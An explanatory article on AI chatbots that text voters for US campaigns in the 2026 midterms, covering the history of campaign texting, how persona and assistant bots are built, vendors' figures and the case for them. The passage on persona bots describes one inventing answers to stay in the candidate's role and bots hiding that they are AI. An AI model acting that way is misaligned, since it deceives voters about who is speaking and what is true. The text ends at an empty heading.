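# AI Texting Bots That Speak for Candidates in the 2026 US Midterms

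## Campaign texting and the reports of July 2026

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, some political campaigns used AI chatbots to hold text-message conversations with voters. These bots answer people who reply to texts from a campaign or political group. Each bot runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text to write replies word by word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use the same kind of model. The campaign gives the model material it has approved and instructions on how to deal with voters.

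The bots come in two forms. A candidate persona writes in the first person and imitates the candidate's manner, so a voter who asks about a tax bill might get an answer that begins "I voted against it because". A virtual assistant presents itself as an automated helper and refers to the candidate in the third person. In both forms, the campaign or group has authorised the bot. When vendors of texting bots refer to "the candidate's voice", they mean a style of writing, not recorded or cloned speech.

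NPR, the US public radio network, reported on the bots to a national audience on 12 July 2026. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) described companies that were training bots to sound like candidates. Over the previous decade or so, campaigns had come to depend on text messages, and many recipients had grown tired of them.

### How campaigns came to rely on texts

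Melissa Michelson, a political scientist at Menlo College in California, ran one of the early experiments. She worked with local election officials to send unsolicited texts to registered voters in San Mateo County, and turnout rose. She did not expect candidates to copy her, because she thought the law would stop them. Smithsonian Magazine's *How the 2020 Presidential Race Became the ‘Texting Election’* recounts that fundraisers were the first to adopt texting. In 2012 the Federal Election Commission allowed political donations by text, and the Obama and Romney campaigns hurriedly set up programmes with less than six months left in the race.

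Those early texts mostly asked for money. Bernie Sanders's campaign for the 2016 Democratic nomination introduced peer-to-peer texting, which was closer to a conversation. A volunteer logs on to a shared platform, where software pulls voters' names, phone numbers and locations from public and private databases and inserts them into a script. The volunteer sends each message from a real phone number and handles the replies. The Sanders programme, run by Daniel Souweine, once texted 100,000 people in seven states asking them to come and knock on doors in Iowa, and five per cent said yes. Rival companies soon sold the method to both parties, including GetThru and Hustle for Democrats and RumbleUp and Opn Sesame for Republicans.

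Campaigns needed volunteers partly for legal reasons. According to MPR News' *Getting lots of political messages on your phone?* (2020), federal law let campaigns text individual voters as long as a person pressed "send", but prohibited bulk texts to people who had not asked for them. A campaign that wanted to reach a million strangers therefore needed many people to send the texts and handle the replies.

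It also needed phone numbers, which come from the voter file, a campaign's database of contact details, history and notes for each voter. Drusch (2026) explains in *‘There’s no way to stop them’* that both parties buy data, including mobile numbers, to build their voter files.

Glover, Gursky and colleagues (2020), in *Peer-to-Peer Texting and the 2020 U.S. Election*, linked the growth of campaign texting that year to pandemic limits on door-to-door canvassing. They also warned that personal messages on private phones are hard for outsiders to check. Josh Justice, who runs the peer-to-peer platform Peerly, gave Javaid a longer list of causes: phone banks shrank as landlines disappeared, people grew wary of opening the door to strangers, and social media companies stand between candidates and voters. Justice sells texting, so he has an interest in dismissing the alternatives, but the pandemic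 explanation does not rely on his account.

Nobody seems to know exactly how many texts went out. Souweine's guess that autumn was "easily a billion". The Trump campaign said it alone would send more than a billion by Election Day. Tech for Campaigns, a nonprofit that supplies digital help to Democrats, later put the total for the last three months of the race at 11.6 billion, according to Campaigns & Elections' *New Studies Show the Impact Texting Can Have on Voter Turnout*. The group also found that turnout was 0.7 percentage points higher among people it had texted than among untexted people in the same districts. That is a small difference, but a text costs very little to send.

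### Overuse and the phone filters

The low cost of texting also made it a nuisance, because campaigns sent so many messages. Robokiller, which sells call blocking, estimated that Americans received 15 billion political texts in 2022 and 384 million political calls, or about 39 texts for every call. Washingtonian (2024) put the average at 50 messages for every phone in the country. Alex Quilici, the head of YouMail, another blocking company, told the magazine in 2024 that the political texts sent by July already outnumbered those sent in all of 2023, and that by early October they made up as much as half of all automated texts. Both companies profit when people are annoyed by unwanted calls and texts, and their totals are estimates, but there is little doubt that political texting grew.

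Simon Vodrey, a political marketing expert at Carleton University in Ottawa, warned in 2020 that campaigns might "overplay their hand". Four years later, Woodward, Amy and Cooper (2024) talked to people at Harris and Trump rallies for the Associated Press article *Ping! Americans are getting showered ‘all day, every day’*. Even among people keen enough to attend a rally, more had stopped reading campaign texts than welcomed them. One man in Georgia called his dozen texts a day "background noise". Replying "stop" should take a person off one campaign's texting list, but Drusch pointed out that the number stays in the voter file, where later campaigns and outside groups can find it.

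No total for 2026 deserves much weight. Mesmer (2026), in *Political texts are surging in 2026*, wrote in October for a Tampa television station that the number of political texts had "surged into the tens of billions". On the eve of the election, Mesmer (2026), in *Political text messages*, reported "record volumes". Both descriptions are believable given the estimate of 15 billion for 2022, but neither is precise enough to measure the growth.

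Phone makers had meanwhile begun to help people ignore campaign texts. In July 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, circulated a memo against iOS 26, Apple's upcoming iPhone software, which could sort texts from unknown senders into a separate inbox. Daring Fireball's *Republican Election Group Is Attempting to Organize Against Text Message Filtering* (2025) relayed a Punchbowl News report that the committee feared losing $25 million in fundraising.

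There was little sign of the loss afterwards. Six months later, Nicole Schlinger, whose firm CampaignHQ runs calls and texts for Republican campaigns, wrote in Campaigns & Elections' *What iOS 26 Actually Means for Campaign Calls and Texts* that Apple had left the filters off by default and that many people had not turned them on. She reported that replies and opt-outs in her firm's text programmes had stayed at about their old rates. Schlinger has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and she published percentages for phone calls but not for text replies. Still, her account is plausible, because a filter that most people never switch on would have very little effect.

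So the filters probably worried campaigns more than they blocked texts, and fatigue was the larger problem. Both gave campaigns a reason to want texts that people would answer. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* presents the texting company Convos as a response to both pressures. Instead of a block of information and a link, the voter gets a starter text, a short first message, usually written by a person, that is meant to draw a reply. In peer-to-peer texting, a successful starter text created more work because a volunteer had to answer every reply. An LLM can answer thousands of people at once.

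### Ashley and Jennifer

Campaigns first tried the idea in phone calls. In December 2023 Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat seeking to unseat Representative Scott Perry in Pennsylvania, began using an AI caller named Ashley, which Civox had built with Conversation Labs. The companies said it was the first use anywhere of interactive AI campaign calls tailored to each recipient. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Pa. congressional candidate became the first in the world* reports that Ashley called thousands of likely primary voters, answered questions about Daniels's platform in several languages, and offered a call from a real person when it had no answer. Campaign staff could then read the transcripts, look for common themes and follow up with voters.

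Ashley, Civox's first AI phone caller, already had most of the features that vendors were selling for text messages in 2026, including transcripts. But Ashley told people that it was an AI and that it was recording the call. Civox released a second caller, Jennifer, in 2024, which also announced that it was an AI. The company deliberately gave both callers robotic voices so that listeners who missed the announcement would still notice that the voice sounded unnatural.

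A text message has no voice that can be made to sound robotic. Text from an LLM looks the same as text from a volunteer or the candidate, so without a written disclosure, voters can judge only by the speed and polish of the replies. Civox had also given its callers their own names, and Ashley spoke for Daniels without ever claiming to be her.

### What NPR reported

Javaid found that campaigns were paying several companies for AI text conversations. Aaron Sheeks, chief executive of aKillion, told her that many of his current clients were running for office. Tom Carroll of Convos said his company had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was about halfway to its goal of more than 100 in 2026. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, reported 2.5 million texts so far that year and between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations.

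These are the vendors' own numbers. Javaid also gave a response rate of 5 to 10 per cent, whereas Santalucia's totals come to roughly one conversation for every 80 to 125 texts. Both can be right if Santalucia's count of texts includes follow-up messages and the bot's own replies, or if he does not count a bare "stop" as a conversation, but Javaid's readers could not tell which explanation applies.

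Nearly everyone she quoted had a stake. Besides the three vendors, she quoted Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist whose nonprofit encourages conservative campaigns to adopt new technology. On the other side, Justice of Peerly and Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which serves progressive groups, criticised a product that competes with their own. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns doubted that AI could rescue a channel people already hate. Having a stake does not make any of them wrong, and they know the business better than anyone else. The one ordinary voter, Stefanie Party of Cleveland, complained of up to five political texts a day, but her quoted remarks don't indicate that she had ever dealt with a bot.

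Javaid printed no transcripts and named no candidate who used a persona. She wrote that it was difficult to determine how many campaigns were using the technology, and the vendors told her that their clients were not keen on going public. The closest her article comes to a count is Carroll's figure of about fifty, which covers one company.

Javaid's opening line, that AI platforms are training bots "to sound like political candidates", fits aKillion much better than Convos. Andrew Missey, who founded Convos with Carroll, had described its product to Campaigns & Elections as a virtual assistant, and said that the company encourages campaigns to disclose the AI in the starter text. Three weeks before Javaid's article, aKillion's partner Subtext, which supplies the texting system, had announced a "candidate persona" that replies "in the candidate's voice". This is good evidence, from the sellers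 themselves, that a persona was on the market by June 2026. Neither Javaid nor the announcement gives the number of candidates who had bought one. Subtext mentioned a "major D.C.-focused campaign" but did not name it.

All the July reports on these bots trace back to one NPR article, by Javaid, so their number adds nothing to the evidence. NPR's member stations reprint its stories, sometimes under new headlines. This one appeared in Columbus, Ohio, as *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* and on Texas Public Radio as *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI*. WNYC in New York kept NPR's headline about ethical concerns.

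Independent reporting appeared before and after the July reports. Deseret News (2026) interviewed Carroll in May about chatbots that draw on a candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points. On 30 October, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) was the first of these reports to name a candidate. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, was using AI chatbots to text voters even though he called himself "personally pretty against AI".

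### In what sense the bots impersonate anyone

Impersonating someone usually means posing as them without permission. The AI robocall that imitated President Biden's voice before the January 2024 New Hampshire primary was impersonation in this sense, and so are most political deepfakes, which are AI-made recordings and images that show real people saying or doing things they never said or did. A candidate persona is different because the candidate, or at least the campaign, has approved it.

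If the word still fits, it is because the voter may come to believe that the candidate is texting them personally. Campaigns were encouraging that belief long before they had LLMs. Woodward and colleagues quoted an October 2024 text that began "Hi Chris, it's Kamala Harris," and noted that both parties played on the fantasy that famous people were texting voters personally. Few people would call that message a fraud. Like the signed form letter and the ghostwritten speech, it is a convention that most adults see through.

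A persona stretches the convention because it writes new sentences for each voter, whereas staff wrote the Harris text before it went out and someone could approve every word. Subtext advertised its version as needing no "manual oversight", although it does pass sensitive conversations to a human staffer. The candidate has authorised a way of speaking and the source material, but may never see the first-person statements sent to voters.

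The other change comes when the voter writes back. If a voter replies to a mass text sent in Kamala Harris's name, she doesn't answer, and the pretence that she is texting personally fails. An AI persona replies within seconds and on topic, which makes the pretence more convincing. How far voters are fooled depends on what the campaign has told them. A persona that identifies itself as an AI at the outset is closer to an actor in a known role than to an impostor.

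None of this applies to a virtual assistant that identifies itself as one. If its makers omit that disclosure, they may deceive a voter into thinking a human volunteer is writing, but the voter has no reason to think the writer is the candidate.

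## How the bots are built and what they do

A candidate persona and a virtual assistant are largely the same software. In both, a program combines the voter's text with the campaign's instructions and some of its documents, then sends everything to an LLM, which writes the reply. For example, suppose a voter texts the campaign of Ellen Ruiz, an invented state senator running for Congress, to ask what she would do about schools.

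### Loading the material

Ruiz's staff begin by uploading documents. Andrew Missey of Convos told Campaigns & Elections that his clients supply biographies, platforms, policies and information about events. For a Wisconsin Supreme Court race in spring 2026, the company also gave its bot the candidate's voting history and practical details about the election, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*, a reprint of the Deseret News interview with Tom Carroll. Subtext says that IONCandidate, the candidate persona it launched with aKillion in June, needs the campaign's official platform, the candidate's voting record and approved messaging.

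Vendors call this step training, which is a little misleading. Engineers train an LLM by running enormous amounts of text through it and adjusting its billions of internal numbers until it predicts words well. A state senator's website and speeches contain far too little text for that. A company could use them to adjust an existing model slightly, which engineers call fine-tuning, but CBS News described something simpler: models "loaded with campaign-approved material" and given instructions. In that arrangement, the model itself is unchanged, and the software supplies it with the campaign's documents when they are needed. If Ruiz changes her mind about a bill, her staff can replace a page, and the bot will give the next voter her new position.

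Speaking about the Wisconsin bot in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), Carroll contrasted Convos with ChatGPT and Gemini, which use LLMs to create new content, and said that his product relies solely on its client's data. Taken literally, this is hard to believe, because he told Javaid that the bot replies within 30 seconds, in any language, to whatever the person is asking. Nobody could write all those answers in advance, so a model has to compose them, and no model learned its languages from one political group's briefing papers. The claim makes sense if Carroll meant that the facts come from the client. That restriction is worthwhile, but it is a rule about what the bot should use and doesn't remove the rest of the model's knowledge.

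### The starter text

Eric Wilson, the Republican strategist, told Javaid that in almost all cases a human writes and sends the first message, and the AI steps in only if the recipient engages. Campaigns & Elections reports that the AI agent in Convos sends the starter texts. The two accounts are compatible if a person decides the wording and software sends the message, although Wilson describes a human doing both.

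Convos's formula for these texts is one sentence that introduces the sender and asks a question. In Wisconsin, its text introduced the sender as "a virtual assistant" and asked whether the voter had any questions about the candidate's record. Ruiz's version might give her name, say she is running for Congress and ask which issue matters most to the voter this year.

### How the model writes an answer

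Suppose the voter writes back, "what's she going to do about schools". The LLM has no lasting memory of Ruiz or this voter, so for every message the software builds a prompt, the text the model reads before it writes. The prompt normally contains the campaign's standing instructions, passages from its documents, the conversation so far and the voter's new message.

To find these passages, the software searches the loaded documents for the few paragraphs closest in meaning to the voter's question, then copies them into the prompt. Engineers call this retrieval. In this example, it might find Ruiz's education page and the record of her vote for a school funding bill. A campaign with only a few pages of material could skip the search and put everything in the prompt each time. The vendors' public descriptions fit this standard design but do not explain the engineering.

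The model then writes its reply word by word, and each word depends on everything in the prompt. If the prompt includes a record of the vote, the model is much more likely to write that Ruiz supported the bill than that she opposed it. A correct answer is still not guaranteed, because the model composes each reply, whereas older automatic-reply software pasted in a stored one.

Public chatbots showed how much the documents matter during the California primary of June 2026. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) reports what campaign technologists found when they collected hundreds of chatbot responses about the governor's race. Models that searched the web gave current answers and took in news within a few hours, while those that fell back on their training were out of date. Some mentioned a well-known candidate's 2020 presidential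 bid but had no information about his run for governor. Higher Ground Labs invests in campaign technology, so it has some interest in persuading campaigns to worry about this, but the error is what one would expect from a model without current documents.

Swenson reported in *Congressional candidate's voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment* that Ashley, Shamaine Daniels's AI phone caller, answered accurately about the candidate's positions but gave false information once the conversation went off topic. A campaign texting bot has the same weakness whenever a voter asks about something its documents do not cover.

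The campaign also gives the bot instructions that set its role, its tone, the subjects it should avoid and what it should try to get the voter to do. According to *The Impact*, the newsletter of MFStrategies, a Democratic consulting firm that works with Convos, the bot's tasks include encouraging people to donate, volunteer, attend an event or vote. Ruiz's staff instructed her bot to look for chances to do this, so it would probably go beyond the school funding vote and might mention a town hall on Thursday.

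Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how reliably models follow such instructions before running the experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They wrote one set of instructions for an assistant that would argue for universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, and another for an assistant that would argue against it. They wanted both to raise the subject about equally often, so they tested their drafts by replaying the opening messages of real conversations. In the first test, the assistant brought up basic income in 8 of 40 conversations under the favourable instructions and in 2 of 40 under the hostile ones. After revision the rates were closer, at 30 and 23 per cent on 100 new messages. In live use the gap was wider than these short tests had suggested.

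Those were general-purpose assistants, with a much subtler task than answering questions about a state senator, but the lesson carries over to campaign bots. Changing a few paragraphs of instructions was enough to make one model argue either side, but even after testing, the researchers could not fully predict how often it would do so. A campaign that tests its bot on a few dozen sample questions probably overestimates how much it has learned about the bot.

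Some vendors check the model's draft before sending it. The notes to Carroll's interview on the podcast Tech Talks Daily (2026) mention "multiple validation checks" to reduce misinformation and keep messages consistent, but don't explain them. A common method is to have a second model compare the draft with the approved documents. This should catch some errors, but the second model can also make mistakes.

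### Writing as the candidate or as an assistant

Ruiz's staff decide in the model's instructions whether the bot claims to be her. If they tell the model to write as Ruiz, the voter reads "I voted for the school funding bill." If they tell it to write as her campaign's automated assistant, the same model, working from the same passage, writes "Senator Ruiz voted for the school funding bill." Switching between the two takes a few lines of instructions. A vendor that sells a persona and one that sells an assistant have therefore made different choices about the product, and either could switch without building anything new.

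To imitate a candidate's manner, a model needs samples to copy, preferably things the candidate wrote or said without much help. Government Technology reported that Kloiber, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Kentucky, and a close friend built an app based on "reams" of Kloiber's writing and speech, which generated letters over his signature. Tens of thousands of Democratic voters received such letters, which the app tailored to their work, neighbourhood and voting history. The letters were one-way, unlike a texting bot's messages, but a bot that speaks as a candidate would need the same sort of source material to sound like that person.

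Subtext lists a platform, a voting record and approved messaging as sources for IONCandidate. These are good sources for what a candidate thinks but poor ones for how the candidate talks, since staff write much of this material and a voting record has no style. Unless campaigns also supply speeches and personal writing, the bot's version of "the candidate's voice" may read like the campaign's press releases in the first person.

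The two forms also handle gaps in the documents differently. Suppose the voter asks whether Ruiz's children went to public school, and nobody has loaded the answer. An assistant can say it doesn't have that information and offer to pass the question on. A persona would sound absurd saying it doesn't know where its own children went to school, so it has to dodge, drop the pretence or make something up. An LLM playing a role tends to stay in it, which makes dropping the pretence less likely. Careful instructions can reduce the problem.

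### Hard cases and opt-outs

Voters reply to campaign texts in many ways. In *Political SMS Solved Scale. But Not Replies*, published in Campaigns & Elections, Carroll describes one voter asking for a polling place, another challenging a policy, and a third sending something that reads like a request to stop. Occasionally, he writes, a message raises a safety or compliance concern. Carroll, who sells a remedy, argues that campaigns have learned to send texts in bulk without planning for the replies, a problem familiar to anyone who has staffed a busy inbox.

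The software therefore has to sort messages as well as answer them. MFStrategies describes automatic tags for each reply's topic, sentiment and level of support, which can show campaigns who needs a call from a human. Campaigns may also keep the tags as data. According to Tech Talks Daily, Convos puts urgent conversations first. If Ruiz's voter wrote that someone had threatened her outside an early-voting site, a well-designed system would stop the bot and alert staff.

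IONCandidate also hands difficult conversations to staff. This is consistent with Subtext's promise of no "manual oversight" only if oversight means reading the routine conversations. In that case, nobody on the campaign needs to look at a message until the software has classified it as difficult. If the software wrongly classifies a conversation as easy, the bot keeps texting in the candidate's name, and staff may never find out.

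A campaign can do more, for example by reading a daily sample of ordinary conversations. But that takes labour, and saving labour is much of what the vendors are selling. Mitchell (2026), in *aKillion & Subtext launch AI texting tool for campaigns*, quoted an adviser to a regional campaign who was pleased that staff could concentrate on strategy "while the AI handles the frontline engagement and data collection".

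Bots need to handle requests to stop separately because campaigns have a legal duty to honour them. The simplest system looks for the word STOP, but Carroll (2026) pointed out in *Campaign texting now routine; managing responses is not* that people opt out in many other ways. A keyword filter would miss "lose my number", and a crude one might treat "stop cutting school budgets" as a request to leave the list. An LLM can usually tell from context whether someone wants to opt out, and Missey told Campaigns & Elections that Convos's system does this. This is one of the more convincing arguments for using a language model, because it benefits the voter at least as much as the campaign.

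Even when a bot recognises an opt-out request, the voter may keep getting texts. Carroll also described campaigns that text from several numbers or through several vendors, so a voter who opts out with one number keeps hearing from another. A better model would not fix this, because someone still has to connect the opt-out lists.

Voters who don't opt out can keep texting the bot. Carroll told KSL that anyone who had received a text from Convos could reply at any time for the rest of the campaign and get an immediate answer. Ruiz's voter could return in October to ask where to vote, and the software would put together a new prompt and repeat the process.

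### Three vendors

IONCandidate is the clearest example of a candidate persona on the market. aKillion supplies the AI, which it sells to other industries as "AI employees", and Subtext supplies the texting system, which newsrooms, musicians and sports teams also use. The two companies advertise IONCandidate mainly as a way to handle thousands of conversations at once with few staff, and they suggest that political committees could spend the savings on advertising.

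Convos's virtual assistant began as PubSent. Carroll introduced it in *PubSent*, a post on the website Product Hunt, as an agent for "Gathering Public Sentiment" and invited people to try to break it. He hoped it would eventually become an all-in-one assistant that constantly measured constituents' mood. A virtual assistant also suits clients who are not candidates. Defend Our Courts, the group that hired Convos in Wisconsin, was separate from the campaign of the judge it supported, so it would have been inappropriate for the group to write to voters as her.

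Javaid described Vector Political as a firm focused on generative-AI texting but did not specify whether its agent writes as the candidate. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the firm, told her that some people talk to the agent for hours.

### What the vendors' figures add up to

All three vendors or their clients have published results, which look like this:

| Bot | Texts | Reported response | Reported outcome |
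|---|---|---|---|
| Vector Political, 2026 up to July | 2.5 million sent | 5–10% of people | 20,000–30,000 conversations |
| IONCandidate, one "D.C.-focused" campaign | nearly 71,000 sent | 2% | 115 contributions |
| Convos, Wisconsin, spring 2026 | sent to more than 1.1 million people | over 10,000 people, about 0.9% | more than 10,000 conversations |

Santalucia's count of 20,000 to 30,000 conversations probably includes only long exchanges, not every reply. If each text went to a different person and 5 to 10 per cent replied, Vector received between 125,000 and 250,000 replies, at least four times his count. According to Javaid's article, about 10 to 20 per cent of the people who respond go on to exchange ten or more texts. On these assumptions, Vector had between 12,500 and 50,000 long exchanges, a range that includes Santalucia's total.

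The assumption that Vector texted each person only once is weak. If it texted 500,000 people five times each, a 5 per cent response would produce 25,000 replies, and each could count as a conversation. Long exchanges are still the better explanation, because that explanation uses a figure already in the article and doesn't require guessing how often Vector texted people.

Convos evidently counts conversations differently from Vector, so the two companies' totals aren't directly comparable. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that over 10,000 people responded, and KSL reported more than 10,000 conversations, so Convos seems to count any reply as a conversation. If it counted only long exchanges, and Wisconsin voters were as talkative as Vector's, its total would drop to between 1,000 and 2,000.

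IONCandidate's reported results are also inconsistent. A 2 per cent response rate to 71,000 texts would mean 1,420 responses. Subtext reported that nearly 14 per cent of those who engaged became donors, which would be about 199 people, but it counted only 115 contributions. Repeat gifts cannot explain the difference, because they would make contributions outnumber donors. Rounding cannot explain it either, because even a response rate of 1.5 per cent and a donor share of 13.5 per cent would mean about 144 gifts.

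The most plausible explanation is that "those who engaged" were a smaller group than those who responded. If 115 people were 14 per cent of those who engaged, that group had about 821 members, some 600 fewer than the 1,420 who responded. Those 600 would be 0.84 per cent of 71,000, which fits Subtext's report that opt-outs stayed below 1 per cent. The figures are therefore consistent if the company counted "stop" replies as responses but not as engagement. In that case, around two fifths of the advertised responses were opt-out requests.

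Another possible explanation is that the campaign texted some people more than once and calculated the 2 per cent from people, not texts. Or "donors" may include people who followed a link to the donation page but never finished paying. Subtext's usual definition of engagement would widen the gap. Its benchmark report on text marketing counted both clicks and replies (Subtext, 2026), so the people who engaged should outnumber those who replied.

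Subtext also advertised a peak response rate of 4.77 per cent, nearly five times what it called the industry standard, which puts the standard at about 1 per cent. By that measure, the Wisconsin assistant's response rate was roughly average, the campaign with 115 contributions got about twice the average, and Vector claimed five to ten times the average. These rates are not a sound basis for ranking the bots, because a peak is the best result from an unknown number of attempts and the lists were different. Defend Our Courts texted voters it had identified as undecided, who have less reason to answer than a candidate's past supporters.

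Some of the other figures in the IONCandidate announcement are about email, not text conversations. Subtext credited the "AI-managed conversational approach" with an unsubscribe rate of 0.23 per cent, but that is 100 per cent minus the 99.77 per cent retention rate it gave for an email list. It also claimed that email beat industry benchmarks by over 700 per cent when campaigns combined it with IONCandidate's texts. The best email figure, a click-through rate of 6.04 per cent against a benchmark of 0.83 per cent, is about seven times the benchmark, or about 630 per cent higher. Without a similar campaign that sent the emails but did not use the bot, there is no way to tell how much of the difference came from the texting.

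The number of contributions is the most reliable figure in the announcement, because a gift is harder to redefine than a response. Gifts came to 0.16 per cent of the texts sent. M+R, a consultancy that collects results from nonprofits, reported in *Mobile Messaging* (2025) that fundraising texts had an average response rate of 0.14 per cent in 2024. On this measure, the only one with an outside benchmark, IONCandidate's showcase campaign performed about as well as an ordinary fundraising text. The comparison is rough, since nonprofits mostly text people who have signed up, and matching their rate would be a good result for a campaign that texted strangers.

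## The case for AI conversations with voters

Supporters of campaign texting bots usually begin by criticizing ordinary campaign texts, which ask for money or a vote. A person who replies with a question may wait a day for an answer or never get one. Tom Carroll told Javaid that Convos offers "the greatest volunteer you've ever had", one who is fast and fluent in any language. "We're just as much a tool for the voter," he told Deseret News, because voters can text back whenever they like.

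Suppose a nurse comes home from a late shift and texts in Spanish to ask how Ellen Ruiz, the invented state senator, voted on hospital funding. Ruiz's office is closed, and her website has two paragraphs on health care, both in English. A volunteer who reads the message in the morning might not know Spanish or the bill. A bot with the right documents can answer while the nurse is still interested, and the answer helps her even if it doesn't change her vote.

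Voters already ask general-purpose chatbots questions like this. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that people were using them to research candidates and that many welcomed the interaction. Before a school board election, David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI and political persuasion, uploaded an hour-long video of a campaign forum to a chatbot and asked which candidate best matched him. Rand said that such models are "just good clear explainers".

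His example only partly supports the vendors' case, because Ruiz's bot, unlike the chatbot he used, would speak for a candidate. But her staff can give it her latest positions, which a general chatbot may not have.

### Replies at scale

Andrew Missey, Carroll's co-founder, made the case from the campaign's side in *AI Is Changing What Campaigns Should Expect From Voter Outreach* (2026). He wrote that campaigns learned to measure success by how many people they reached because they could not hold conversations with a mass audience. In his account, answering 20,000 replies was harder than sending 100,000 texts. Once people expect real answers, he wrote, an ordinary text blast "feels almost rude". He also thinks that asking for a donation or an afternoon of volunteering works better after a few friendly exchanges than in the first message.

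Missey's round numbers imply a reply rate of 20 per cent, twice the top of the range that Vector Political reported. At the rate Convos got in Wisconsin, 100,000 texts would bring roughly 1,000 replies. The whole Wisconsin programme produced roughly 500 conversations a day, which 25 volunteers could handle at 20 each. A well-organised group could have done much of this work by hand. The case for AI is stronger for campaigns that don't have 25 volunteers, and for replies that arrive late at night.

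The vendors also say campaigns hear more from voters. "We're listening at a scale that campaigns have never listened at before," Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told Javaid. Aaron Sheeks of aKillion said his goal was to "put the microphone back in the hand of the voter", who could discuss police reform, education or taxes with a bot.

Some people who don't sell these bots have made related arguments. Researchers who interviewed campaign professionals wrote in Tech Policy Press that reports on generative AI had paid too much attention to the content it produces and too little to its ability to collect and summarise what voters think. Schneier on Security's *AI and Voter Engagement* called the first uses of AI in American campaigns "uninspiring", partly because candidates used it to optimise a constant stream of emails and texts. The essay argued that AI can transform politics only if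 it changes how campaigns work. A bot that answers voters' questions comes closer to doing that than one that writes more fundraising appeals.

These conversations measure public opinion less accurately than a good poll, because the few people who reply to a campaign text are unlikely to resemble the rest of the district. But they let the voter choose the subject. Someone texting Ruiz's bot can bring up a bridge that has been closed since March, instead of answering a pollster's questions about the economy and health care. Campaign staff may never read about the bridge, however, because software handles most of the exchange and they may see only a summary.

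### Doing more with less

Eric Wilson, whose Center for Campaign Innovation trains conservative campaigns, told Javaid that generative AI "helps campaigns do more with less". The tools can be cheap. The Dallas Express reported that political spending on AI in Texas ranged from six-figure investments by super PACs, outside groups that can raise unlimited money, to software subscriptions under $200. Deseret News suggested that AI may help candidates with small budgets reach more people. It cited Zohran Mamdani, who used chatbots to organise volunteers and attract influencers in the campaign that made him mayor of New York despite establishment opposition. Government Technology reported that Kloiber, the Kentucky Democrat who sent voters AI-written letters, trailed three primary rivals in fundraising.

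But larger organisations can buy the same tools, and so far they seem to be buying more of them. AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026) reports a March survey of 213 members of the American Association of Political Consultants. Among those at firms with more than 25 employees, 61 per cent said their firm paid for enterprise-level or custom AI, compared with 14 per cent at firms with five or fewer. Consulting firms are not campaigns, but this is early evidence against the claim that the technology favours smaller organisations.

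Wilson's argument doesn't depend on small campaigns adopting the bots first, though. A rich campaign could have paid people to answer voters' questions, so a texting bot saves it some wages. A campaign with two employees goes from leaving most questions unanswered to answering nearly all of them. If answering voters helps a campaign at all, the poorer campaign gains more.

### Ace Parsi's decision

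Parsi's support for the technology is more persuasive than that of any of its sellers, because he disliked it. A former community organiser whose family fled Iran when he was a child, he ran for Congress in West Virginia against Riley Moore, the Republican incumbent. The Intelligencer (2026) wrote that Parsi knew he faced a well-financed, well-connected opponent in one of the most Republican states in the country.

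He had built his campaign around listening. Throughout the campaign, he interviewed voters about what mattered to them and posted the interviews on social media. In May, the reporter Derek Redd found him doing this with a microphone outside an early-voting site in Wheeling. According to the News and Sentinel's *Moore bests Parsi in race for West Virginia’s 2nd District* (2026), he also visited every county in the district several times and said that Moore's constituents did not "feel seen" by their congressman.

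Parsi used almost the same words to explain the bots. He told CBS News that his campaign tried to make people "feel seen and listened to", and that "this is another tool to be able to do that". He said using the bots was probably the campaign's most complicated decision.

It was awkward as well as complicated, because he was campaigning against data centres, which house the computers that run AI models. CBS News described his plan as a bill to block new data centres that lacked local support. That is consistent with using AI, since a person can want a say over what gets built nearby and still use a chatbot. The News and Sentinel called it a moratorium, which is harder to reconcile with paying for a service that adds to the demand for data centres.

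His explanation is also about how voters feel, and a fluent bot can make people feel heard even if nobody reads what they wrote. This is less of a worry with Parsi, who plainly spent a lot of time listening to voters himself and used the bots in addition. But a candidate who never went out to meet voters could buy the same software and describe it the same way.

Parsi lost to Moore. With 83 per cent of the vote counted, Parsi had 94,029 votes to Moore's 133,273, or about 41 per cent of their combined total. The result does not show whether the bots helped or hurt him, because nobody knows how he would have done without them.

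### The Dean Machine

Clark Dean, an Atlanta businessman, offered voters a chatbot without texting them first. He was running in the Republican primary for governor of Georgia, a campaign The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) called a "long-shot". In April he put the chatbot on his website and named it the Dean Machine, after his high-school nickname. His campaign's press release, *Georgia Gubernatorial Candidate Clark Dean Launches “Dean Machine”* (PR Newswire, 2026), called it an "AI Persona" based on his words and positions. It could answer at any hour and in several languages, on subjects from property taxes to rural health care.

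The campaign clearly labelled it as an AI tool and not the candidate. "We're not trying to trick anyone," Dean said. He and his team planned to review what people asked. Like Santalucia, he claimed that no candidate had been able to listen on this scale before.

Because voters have to seek out the Dean Machine, it avoids several problems with bots that text first. It doesn't interrupt anyone, and voters know what it is before they type anything. They can also use it without logging in or giving any personal information. A texting bot starts with a phone number, usually from the voter file, so the campaign often knows who is asking.

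The disadvantage of a website bot is that it mostly reaches people who are already curious about the candidate, and a long-shot candidate has few of those. Defend Our Courts could put its assistant in front of more than a million people in Wisconsin, including many who would never visit a judge's website. Dean's version is the easiest to defend, but it does less for a campaign that needs to start conversations with strangers.

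Even this careful press release overstated what the tool offered when it promised a "two-way conversation between the candidate and Georgia families". It then explained, correctly, that the tool's answers were not direct, personal communication from Dean.

### Openness and the candidate's voice

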